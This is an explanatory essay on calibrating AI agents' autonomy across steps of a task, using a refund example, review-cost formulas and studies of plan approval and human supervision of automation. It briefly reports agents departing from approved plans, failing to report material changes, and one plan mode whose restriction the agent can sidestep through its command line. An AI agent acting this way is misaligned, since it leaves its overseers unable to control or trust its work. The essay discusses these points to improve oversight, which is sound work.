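# Should an AI agent's autonomy depend on where a decision falls in a chain?

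## What it means to set an agent's autonomy step by step

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching databases, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. Its autonomy is the extent to which its designers let it work without a user's involvement. Both definitions follow *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which treats autonomy as something developers choose rather than a by-product of capability. A modest agent that runs unsupervised on a simple job therefore has more autonomy than a strong one that must consult its user before each action.

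A long task contains many decisions, and a company doesn't have to supervise them all equally, although people often speak of an agent's autonomy as a single setting. The company might require a person's approval at the start, when the agent decides what to do, or at the end, when money and messages leave the company. One can argue for strictness at either end, or argue that supervision should depend only on a decision's stakes, regardless of its position.

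### The refund example

Suppose a fault in a company's billing software has overcharged some of its customers, and the company asks an agent to refund them. The agent

1. decides who counts as overcharged,
2. picks the customer records that fit,
3. computes the amount due to each customer,
4. drafts the notices, and
5. pays the refunds and sends the notices.

A run is one complete attempt at this task, from the first step to the last. The five steps form a chain of dependent decisions, meaning that later ones take earlier ones as given. When the agent computes amounts at step 3, it does not recheck who belongs on the list. So if its definition at step 1 leaves out customers who changed their plan mid-month, those customers get no record at step 2, no amount, no notice and no money, even if the agent does all the later work correctly. This spread of a mistake from one step into later steps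 that rely on it is called error propagation.

A review point is a place in the chain where a person or an independent checker must approve the work before it continues. Its usefulness depends on the detection rate, the share of actual errors that the reviewer catches. Anchoring, in which an initial value or judgement influences later judgements more than the evidence warrants, may lower that rate. A billing manager who reads the agent's definition before thinking about the question herself may find it more convincing than she should. Medicine has a related term, diagnostic momentum, for when a tentative diagnosis comes to be treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next without fresh examination. In the refund run, "accounts probably affected" at step 1 could become "affected accounts" at step 2 and "refunds due" by step 4 without anyone checking again.

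Mistakes also differ in how hard they are to correct. A decision's reversal cost is what it takes to undo the decision and redo the work built on it, at the time someone finds the mistake. Correcting the definition straight after step 1 means editing a sentence. Correcting it after step 4 means making a new list, new amounts and new notices. Step 5 contains an irreversible action, which is one whose effect outside the agent's workspace nobody can undo. The company cannot unsend the notice, even if it sends a correction. Payments are less clear. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, group them with final submissions and changes to official records as actions that a company can reverse only at considerable cost.

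### When a review is worth its cost

Having a person check everything would defeat the company's purpose in using an agent, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she approves each one, she has not delegated anything, and if she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she will miss what matters to her. They propose that she set conditions in advance for when the agent must stop and hand over to her, but she still has to decide what those conditions should be.

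A simple calculation gives a starting point that all sides can accept. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss avoided if a reviewer catches the error, d the detection rate and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With one, it pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, from the errors that the reviewer misses. The review is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

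p × d × L > c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves the condition in another notation, for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. The quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a version of this rule in 1986, advising them to inspect all incoming parts once the defective fraction exceeded the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) recounts Deming's advice and assumes a test that is always right, so d is 1 and drops out.

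The decision to use a human reviewer should take into account how many faults the reviewer is likely to catch. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the cost of a review with the expected loss from a faulty answer. If an answer has a 30 percent chance of being faulty, a review is worthwhile at 20 percent of the potential loss but not at 40 percent. But if the reviewer catches only half of the faults, the expected saving falls from 30 to 15 percent of the loss, and even the cheaper review is not worthwhile.

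For step 1 of the refund run, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance the agent's definition is wrong, that a billing manager would notice a wrong definition half the time, that catching it would save $20,000 in misdirected payments and repair work, and that her time costs $200. Then p × d × L is 0.10 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $1,000, which is five times the cost of the review. If she caught fewer than one wrong definition in ten, the review would cost more than it saves on average.

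L is only the damage that this particular review prevents, minus the cost of the correction and whatever a later review would have prevented anyway. And d has to cover both catching the error and being able to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much this matters with 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and a limit of 144 reviews. They ranked the answers once by the estimated chance of error alone, and once by that chance multiplied by fixability and severity. Both rankings sent almost the same number of wrong answers to review, but the available evidence was enough to repair about 43 of those errors under the first ranking and about 102 under the second. The repairs followed fixed rules in the benchmark and involved no human reviewers, so the experiment is evidence about how to order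 a review queue, not about how well people correct errors.

The rule is also a simplification. Lonkar points out that reviewers differ in skill, queues cause delay, and reviews can introduce errors.

The rule can be rearranged to give an autonomy threshold, the level of risk above which the agent must stop for review. In the example, the threshold is c ÷ (d × L), or $200 ÷ $10,000, so the agent may settle the definition by itself if the chance that it is wrong is 2 percent or less. Thresholds of this kind go back at least to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, on LookOut, an assistant that scheduled meetings from email. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, went ahead if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds changed with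 circumstances, so that LookOut required a higher probability before acting when the user was deep in other work and an unwanted interruption would be more disruptive. A threshold that changes with a decision's place in the chain would be another adjustment of this kind.

Current practice tends to be cruder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that stops an agent if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. In the refund example, this rule always stops the agent at step 5, but it stops the agent at step 1 only if the agent estimates that its own definition is too likely to be wrong.

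The dispute is over how p, d and L change along the chain. Someone who wants stricter review early will expect L to be largest at step 1, because the four later steps build on any mistake made there. Someone who wants stricter review late will reply that nothing outside the company changes until step 5, and that d may be poor at step 1, when there is little to check the definition against. Someone who thinks position doesn't matter will just estimate the three numbers for each decision.

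How much hangs on error propagation in particular is visible in a small model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is then

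c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise. With propagation, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the book's illustration, the company should leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed when the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8 percent when it is four fifths. The book presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data. Because the model treats all actions as alike, it gives the share of actions to review but not which ones.

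### Three meanings of "stage"

The claim that autonomy should depend on the "stage" is ambiguous, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different things.

A stage can be a place in the chain, such as step 1 or step 5 of the refund run, or it can be a kind of mental work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and argues that designers can automate each to a different degree within the same system. These kinds of work do not always happen in that order. In the refund run, the most important decision, who counts as overcharged, comes before picking records, which is mostly gathering, computing amounts, which is analysis, and paying, which is action. A company that reserved human approval for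 deciding and acting would therefore place its reviewers at both ends of the chain.

Finally, a stage can be a phase of a rollout, in which an agent gets more freedom as it proves reliable. Lonkar recommends starting in "shadow mode", where the system's outputs affect nothing, then moving to human-assisted use, and later automating low-risk items. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four such phases and would let an agent advance only on demonstrated reliability. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), the agent earns autonomy skill by skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that lets an agent install routine updates alone but requires an approved plan for anything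 involving the login system. After some months of experience, the team revises one of these settings and confirms the other. Users seem to do something similar without a formal scheme. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

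In the review rule, a rollout mostly changes p, or at least what the company knows about p, and it can do so at any step. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific computing, illustrates both questions. The agent reads data and edits the user's own files freely, but it needs approval for every job it submits. Evidence of reliability might later justify removing that requirement for some submissions, such as those that follow a repair. That would loosen the limit at one step in the chain and leave the others unchanged.

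The argument over early and late decisions is about where a decision falls in the chain. Even a company that has used its agent for years and trusts it still has to choose whether its billing manager should spend her half hour on the definition or on the payment batch.

### Five levels of autonomy within one run

Comparing an agent's autonomy across steps requires a scale. Feng and colleagues provide one with five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, so that only the division of work between user and agent changes.

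At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator who shares the tasks with the agent and can edit the plan or take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and leads, and asks her for preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it and request changes but does not do the work herself. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs her approval for a consequential action. At level 5 she is an observer with access to the logs and an emergency off-switch.

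Levels 3 and 4 differ the least. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what sort of document the user would like, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. Feng and colleagues see two open problems with the approver's role: the user may start to approve without reading, and the agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. The second problem matters for the refund run because a definition in a planning note is harder to recognise as consequential than a payment.

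The names on this scale can be misleading because they describe the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside an older scale that also has a "consultant" and a "collaborator", but uses those words to describe the AI.

Nothing in the scale requires a run to stay at one level. The company might arrange its refunds like this:

| Step | Division of work | User's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who counts as overcharged | Agent proposes a definition and asks the billing manager about doubtful groups | Consultant (level 3) |
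| 2. Pick the records | Agent runs the search; the manager can read the log | Observer (level 5) |
| 3. Compute the amounts | Agent calculates; the manager can read the log | Observer (level 5) |
| 4. Draft the notices | Agent and manager edit the text together | Collaborator (level 2) |
| 5. Pay and send | Agent prepares the batch and waits for a signature | Approver (level 4) |

Safin and Balta, who adapt the same five levels for public administration, describe two ways of producing such a mixture. A checkpoint is a pause at a predetermined step, regardless of the agent's confidence. It moves autonomy towards level 4 at that step. An escalation is a pause the agent initiates, for instance when its confidence is low. The difference matters for early decisions, because an agent that is confident in a mistake at step 1 will not escalate it but will still pause if there is a checkpoint at that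 step.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) used public documentation to rate 30 deployed agents on the scale of Feng and colleagues, and found that most operate across a range of autonomy levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 and required the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. Several browser agents asked for confirmation only at high-risk steps like logins and payments, which tend to come late in a task.

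One worked example in Safin and Balta, a tool that matches applicants to public funding programmes, resembles the refund case. An agent first turns each programme's written criteria into executable eligibility rules, at level 5, and no person signs off the individual rules. When an applicant later describes her project, the tool stops at a checkpoint so that she can correct the profile it has drawn up of her. The billing company would copy this arrangement if it let the agent decide alone who counts as overcharged and then asked each customer to confirm their details.

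## The case for stricter limits on early decisions

The billing company could do the reverse of what the public-funding tool does. The billing manager would decide who counts as overcharged, and the agent would then find the records, calculate the amounts and pay them without further supervision. The argument for this arrangement has five premises.

1. The first decisions in a run set its goal and determine what information the later steps use.
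2. Correcting one of them therefore prevents many later errors.
3. The person who gave the task often knows what she meant, and the agent cannot work it out from what she wrote.
4. A decision costs least to change before the agent has built anything on it.
5. Once the early decisions are right, the agent will carry them out.

People rarely state the fifth premise, but without it they would have no reason to leave the agent alone afterwards.

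In the review rule, the first two premises imply that L is large at step 1. The third implies that p and d are large there too, because the agent is likely to go wrong on the same points where the manager is likely to notice. For example, she may remember that the company promised a refund to everyone who changed plan in March, although nobody recorded the promise in the database. If this knowledge lets her catch eight wrong definitions in ten instead of five, her review is worth $1,600 instead of $1,000, using the earlier invented numbers. The fourth premise implies that the cost of the correction is low. Researchers have tested this premise by varying when an agent receives a clarification.

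### Setting conditions before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues defend the third premise most fully. A manager who delegates to an employee relies on a shared understanding, since the employee has professional training and knows how the organisation works, and the manager can ask him whether he sees why something matters. An agent has no such background, and talking to it may not correct its misunderstandings. Its user therefore has to write down her reasons before it starts, in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later compare with what it did.

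They call this "anticipatory oversight" and the written conditions a "normative agenda". An agenda contains the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, and considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, as well as the triggers for handing control back to her. For the refunds, the purpose might be to repay everyone the fault affected. The agent might be allowed to issue payments but not to alter accounts. It might favour the customer in doubtful cases, and it might have to stop if the total passed a certain sum.

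Reviewing each action as it happens would not achieve the same thing, in their view, because a series of reasonable actions can add up to something the user would reject. Their correspondence agent, for instance, also declines meetings for the researcher, who leads a group. Each refusal is defensible on its own, since the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most of them fall on students seeking supervision, who tend to ask at short notice. To notice the pattern, the researcher needs a prior commitment to her students against which to judge the whole week.

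Baum and colleagues also draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns for next time. Monitoring is the hardest of these to sustain, because attention drifts. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should do most of their work before and after the agent acts, and step in while it is working only when one of the agreed triggers occurs.

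This supports holding the first decisions, but the position is weaker than the five premises suggest, because the user also inspects the results and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write down everything that matters in advance, and they rely on inspection to find the gaps. That suits an agent that handles correspondence every week, but the refund run happens only once, and a later inspection cannot recall a notice already sent. They also concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. Their argument is philosophical, so other evidence is needed to show whether people can set agendas and inspect results well in practice.

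### Developers who plan with their agents

Some of that evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers oversaw their agents by configuring them before giving them a task, planning the task with them, watching them work, and reviewing the result.

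In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together. The developer questions it, breaks the task into small parts, and sometimes writes the central piece of code herself to show what she wants. The developers' reasons closely match the premises. One said it was better to have a design up front than to change code later. Another had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. A third found that agents often missed what was obvious to people, and so kept telling the agent to write in Python even when this seemed unnecessary.

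The developers rarely watched their agents work, but they talked about reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight, and one approved every line of code. Their practice therefore only partly fits the case for stricter limits on early decisions. The researchers suspect that watching was rare because the developers had already cut their tasks into small pieces, so the interviews are weak evidence about whether an agent can safely work alone through a long run.

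Several developers did rely on the fifth premise. They checked the plan instead of the code because they assumed that the agent had followed the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) tested this assumption on 21,120 runs of a programming agent, SWE-agent, using four language models and eight variations of the plan. The agent fixed more software problems with the standard plan than without one, but it sometimes departed from the plan. Periodic reminders reduced these departures and helped the agent fix more problems.

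A poor plan, however, did more harm than no plan. This is good evidence that early decisions have large effects, and a reviewer who approves a bad plan may make the agent perform worse than it would have without one. Researchers have separately tested whether users improve a plan when they edit it.

### Software that waits for an approved plan

Some software builds in early review. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal (2025) describe Osprey, a system from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for running agents in places such as particle accelerators. They object to agents that choose each step only after finishing the last, because early errors can spread unchecked and people have few natural points to step in before a high-stakes action. Osprey writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, listing what each step needs and produces. The operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

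The laboratory uses Osprey in the control room of its Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that produces X-rays. In one case, a user asked it to move sets of magnets through their range and measure the beam at each point. Osprey planned the search through past data, the measurement script and the final graph from that one request. Operators can switch plan approval on or off, but a person must approve every step that controls the machine. So even the designers of a plan-first system did not rely on the plan alone for steps that could move equipment.

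The main coding agents now offer something similar. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code has a plan mode in which it can read files and propose changes but normally cannot edit the user's code until she approves the plan. She can then approve each edit herself or choose "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. Approving the plan and then choosing auto mode comes close to the early view. Anthropic's training course *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* justifies the early review by the fourth premise, since changing course at that stage is "still a matter of editing a document". For users of a rival tool whose agent has built the wrong thing, Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends undoing the changes, improving the plan and running it again, which is often faster than correcting the agent midway.

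OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Codex, comes closest to stating the whole view. It lists both skipping the plan on complex tasks and watching the agent step by step as common mistakes. But it also tells users to run tests and review the work before accepting it.

Plan approval is also optional in most of these products. Claude Code starts in auto mode on several subscription plans, and Cursor considers planning unnecessary for quick or familiar changes. The protection can be incomplete too. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, users must review the plan even if they have told the agent to approve everything else automatically. But the mode blocks the agent's editing tools and not its command line, through which it can still write files. These guides show what the companies recommend, but they don't measure how many errors the reviews prevent.

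### The refund run under the early view

The refund agent could check the data before proposing a plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a database agent that, while planning, can explore but cannot change files or run destructive commands. If the refund agent could query the billing records under the same limits, it might report that 4,200 customers fit its definition and that 4,900 would fit if the company included those who changed plan mid-month. The manager would then know that the wording affects 700 people, and she would be more likely to notice a mistake than if she had read only the definition.

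Her review would cover the rules for each step, and the agent would apply them alone.

| Step | The manager approves in the plan | The agent does without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who counts as overcharged | The definition, including doubtful groups | Nothing |
| 2. Pick the records | Which database tables to search | The search and the resulting list |
| 3. Compute the amounts | The formula | Each customer's amount |
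| 4. Draft the notices | A model notice | The individual notices |
| 5. Pay and send | A limit on the total | The payments and the sending |

The last column contains the main risk. Suppose the database stores amounts in cents and the agent reads them as dollars. The definition and the formula are correct, but every customer receives a hundred times the correct amount unless the limit on the total stops the payments. A supporter of the early view has to accept some risk of this kind or bring back a review at step 5.

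### When the plan changes during the run

Critics of plan approval can object that the manager approves a vague plan, which the agent then revises. A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T and getting a program that always stops at T, when he needed a setting for how long to stop. Developers in the study said they can't always know beforehand how much detail an agent needs.

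Agents often revise their plans by design. In OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), a guide to replacing old business software, the user has the agent update its plan after each stage and record surprises and decisions in it. JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, for the coding agent Junie, likewise treats the plan as something to update when requirements change. This is sensible, since an agent learns about a problem by working on it. But after enough revisions, the agent is no longer following the plan that the manager approved.

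Requiring a new approval for any material change, meaning one that could have affected the manager's decision to approve, relies on the agent to recognise such changes. Suppose that at step 2 the agent discovers that the records don't show when customers changed plan. It uses the date of their next invoice instead and notes this as a technical fix. The substitution removes many of the mid-month customers whom the manager had chosen to include. She would want to know, but by the third premise the agent cannot infer what she meant, so it can't be relied on to realise this.

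The reply still partly holds despite this difficulty, because it is easier to see that a change might matter than to know the right answer. The agent may recognise that the invoice date affects who gets a refund without knowing which customers the manager wants to include. In other cases it will not recognise that it has changed anything, so it cannot report the change. The developer whose agent made a second, conflicting decision hours after the first said the agent had forgotten the earlier one. Agents have improved since those interviews in 2025, but the products still do little to encourage them to stop. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, and Anthropic describes returning to plan mode as something the user does.

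If the agent reports 60 percent of the material changes to the manager, and she catches half of the errors in those, she catches only 30 percent of the errors overall. The share may be even lower, since the agent is least likely to report the changes whose importance it has misunderstood.

The company could let ordinary software, rather than the agent, decide when to stop, but instructions are often hard to turn into reliable automatic checks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports an attempt to convert 6,552 explicit instructions that developers had written for their coding agents. The attempt produced checks for 62.9 percent of them, but for only 48.5 percent of those about security. In a manual spot-check, only 71.3 percent of the accepted checks faithfully tested the instruction. If that sample is representative, about 45 percent of the instructions ended up with a sound check,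 even though developers had already written them down clearly.

A second AI model could also compare the work with the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) contains instructions for such an evaluator, which finds the original plan in the record of a run and notes each deviation before every revision. The company then doesn't have to rely on the agent to report on itself. However, the evaluator reads the record of the whole run, so the company would need to adapt it to stop a payment in time. It also has no more information than the agent about promises that nobody wrote down.

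The version of the plan a reviewer uses also matters. Anthropic's course tells engineers to update the plan whenever the work departs from it, and a later review compares the finished code with the plan. A reviewer who looks only at the updated version will find that the code matches it, even if the departure was a mistake. She would have to read the logged revisions to see what had changed.

For the refunds, the best arrangement is probably a short list of things the agent may not change without approval, such as the definition, the database fields it uses, the formula and the limit on the total. Software would pause the run if any of these changed, or if the number of matching customers moved by more than, say, 2 percent. This would catch the switch to invoice dates even if the agent thought it unimportant, but it would miss a misreading that left both the wording and the count unchanged.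 The manager would also have to be available throughout the run, because a problem with the definition may not appear until the agent is drafting notices at step 4.

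## The case for stricter limits on late decisions

An agent that reads cents as dollars will overpay every customer a hundredfold, even if the billing manager has approved a perfect plan. Someone who checked the payment file before it went to the bank would probably notice the error. The opposite policy to plan approval lets the agent define the group, pick the records, compute the amounts and draft the notices alone, but makes it wait for the manager's approval before step 5. Recent work on AI agents, the economics of production lines, and experiments on people who supervise automated machinery support this policy.

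### Review before anything leaves the company

Until step 5, everything the refund agent produces stays in the company's own files. A wrong definition may have led to a wrong list, wrong amounts and wrong notices, but no customer has seen them. If the manager stops the run before then, the company loses only some time and the agent's work.

A review at this point can also catch errors from every earlier step. Suppose each of the first four steps independently has a 10 percent chance of introducing an error. The finished batch will then contain at least one error in 34 percent of runs. A review right after step 1 can catch only errors in the definition, so p in the review rule is much larger at the end. The manager still has to find the error, and by then she may be anchored on the agent's work.

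Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose something close to this policy. They argue that constant requests for approval tire people and produce superficial consent, so it matters where the checkpoints go. They would concentrate them before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and where uncertainty is high or the action affects people other than the user. An approval that comes after a payment or a message "records consent too late". A step that only reads data may need no interruption.

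They also say that a review is only worthwhile if the reviewer has the right evidence, a basis for judgement that is independent of the agent, and the power to stop the action. If the refund agent writes the summary that the manager reads before signing, the manager's basis for judgement is not independent, because the system that did the work is also explaining why it is correct.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an agent's developers have met these conditions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly showed how the agent's access to tools worked and 37 clearly showed what records it kept, but only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints fell and only 4 clearly showed whether an independent validator checked the work. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and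 developers may have controls they don't describe. The audit is evidence about disclosure and can't show how many agents lack a checkpoint before payment.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

If irreversible actions are rare, a company can review all of them with little effort. The largest set of figures on how rare they are comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the agents of Anthropic's customers. A tool call is a single action, such as searching a database or sending an email. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call and judged only 0.8 percent of them to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

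Claude also classified 80 percent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval, and 73 percent as involving a person in some way. Anthropic considers these estimates of human involvement too high because its checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when they did not.

The 0.8 percent figure also has limits. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, and the sample gives such jobs extra weight. An agent that answers customers' letters would presumably have a higher share of irreversible actions. Some of the calls were probably simulated. Anthropic could see only separate calls, not the runs they belonged to, so although its figures show that irreversible actions are rare, they don't show whether those actions come late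 in a run.

A share of calls is also a poor guide to the reviewer's workload. If the refund agent sends 4,200 notices one at a time, it takes 4,200 irreversible actions. A manager who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them, so she would have to approve them as a batch.

Data from Anthropic's coding agent give the company no reason to leave out a fixed checkpoint before payment and rely on the agent to stop before a final action. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35 percent of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 percent were to clarify a vague request, and only 11 percent were to get approval before an action. Coding agents may have few final actions to ask about, so the low figure doesn't prove that they overlook them.

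Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because it expects them to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A checkpoint before the few irreversible actions avoids most of that friction. But it is still a prescribed form of oversight, and Anthropic would rather rules focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

### Why the most reliable worker goes last

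Economists have a separate argument for care at the end of a chain. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product, as the failure of O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In one part of the paper, tasks are done in sequence, and workers can catch a mistake before wasting more work on a spoiled item. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the result was acceptable.

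A small example shows why the more careful worker goes last. A workshop starts 100 items, and each passes through two stages with a different worker at each. The careful worker succeeds with 95 percent of items and the careless one with 80 percent. A failure destroys the item and is visible to everyone, so nobody works on that item again.

| | Careless worker first | Careful worker first |
|---|---|---|
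| Items worked on at stage 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Items that reach stage 2 | 80 | 95 |
| Finished items | 76 | 76 |
| Total pieces of work | 180 | 195 |

Both arrangements produce 76 finished items, but the workshop does 15 fewer pieces of work if the careful worker is last, because the careless worker's failures happen before anyone has done the second stage.

Kremer proves the general result by letting two workers swap jobs. An item's price rises along the line, because each stage adds labour. If the less reliable worker has the later job, a swap raises the pair's combined income by

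(later price − earlier price) × (higher success rate − lower success rate).

With prices of $1,000 and $200 and the success rates above, the gain is $800 × 0.15, or $120. Since both factors are positive, an arrangement that puts the less reliable worker in the later job cannot last in a competitive market.

Costinot, Vogel and Wang (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Global Supply Chains*, apply the same reasoning to countries. In their model, a product passes through a continuous series of stages, each country makes mistakes at its own constant rate, and a mistake destroys the item. They prove that under free trade the countries with the lowest mistake rates take the latest stages.

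The same reasoning applies to an agent if its manager's supervision makes a step more reliable. A manager who can supervise only one step should choose the last, because a failure there would destroy the most accumulated work.

The argument assumes that a mistake destroys the product at once and that someone notices. Some agent failures are like this. If the refund agent writes a payment file in the wrong format, the bank rejects it and the run stops. Even then the comparison with a workshop is imperfect, because the company can rebuild the file if it has kept a copy of the amounts and notices from step 4, whereas Rembrandt could not restore a canvas after spoiling the face.

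### When nobody notices the mistake

A wrong definition at step 1 doesn't stop the run. The agent keeps working from it, as a factory would keep working on a part with a hidden crack. If the workshop's failures are also hidden, the second worker handles all 100 items whichever worker goes first. Both orders then take 200 pieces of work to produce 76 good items, so putting the careful worker last no longer has an advantage.

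Costinot and colleagues examine this case in an extension of their model. Each country has a probability of noticing its own mistakes, which they call its quality control. An item with an unnoticed mistake continues along the line, and the final product is worthless. An earlier mistake wastes more labour at later stages, so other things equal, countries with better quality control should take the early stages. Countries that make few mistakes still tend to belong in the late stages. Rich countries are likely to be better at both avoiding and noticing mistakes, so their place in the chain depends on which effect is stronger.

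This is a serious problem for the production argument for late review. A manager who checks an agent's work is looking for mistakes, so her role is closer to quality control than to that of a careful worker. For hidden errors, then, the economics favours putting her early in the chain.

A supporter of late review can reply that the model leaves out the damage an error does after it leaves the company. In the model, a defective product is merely worthless, but a wrong payment or a false notice does further harm once it is sent. In the workshop example, suppose the careless worker is first, the failures are hidden, and there is only one inspector, who never misses a defect. If she inspects after stage 1, she removes 20 bad items and saves 20 pieces of work, but 4 items that fail at stage 2 reach customers. If she inspects after stage 2, she saves no work but stops all 24 bad items.

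A wrong payment usually does more harm than wasting the agent's work, so the reply works for the refund run. But it depends on harm to customers, which was already the reason for a review before step 5. The production argument adds little to that reason unless errors are visible at once and the work they ruin is hard to redo.

### Keeping the final choice with a person

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, gives a different reason to keep a person at the end of the chain. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four stages. In a hospital, for example, a system may flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. A doctor might accept an automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment herself.

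They advise judging automation at each stage mainly by its effect on the people who work with it, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Reliable automation can do much of the information work, but they recommend more restraint for risky decisions, because people who no longer make the decisions may lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested such a division of work in an experiment with pilots. They worked without automation, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which a computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Both forms of automation reduced tracking errors compared with manual work, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers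 concluded, based on performance alone, that pilots should keep control of the final release.

A 2014 meta-analysis gives broader evidence from 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or extended to later stages. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The average correlations were as follows.

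| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree has farther to fall. The effect was strongest when the more automated system selected actions and the less automated one only analysed information. Six experiments compared systems of these two kinds, but only two of them measured performance after a failure. The correlation between the degree of automation and that performance was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of what is happening.

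Three features of the meta-analysis limit its use here. First, it compares kinds of mental work rather than places in a chain, and a decision can come first, as it does in the refund run. Second, the failures behind the −0.34 were complete breakdowns in which a person had to take over the work, whereas a refund agent with a wrong definition would keep running. Third, the benefit seems to come from choosing, and a manager who signs a finished batch may not choose anything. The research would better support having her decide which groups to pay, with the agent's figures in front of her.

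The effect is in dispute. Most of the 18 experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) instead tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a team that includes three of the meta-analysis's four authors, argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation) that the simulation and its measures were too limited to support that conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning have also written, in an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, that models based on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

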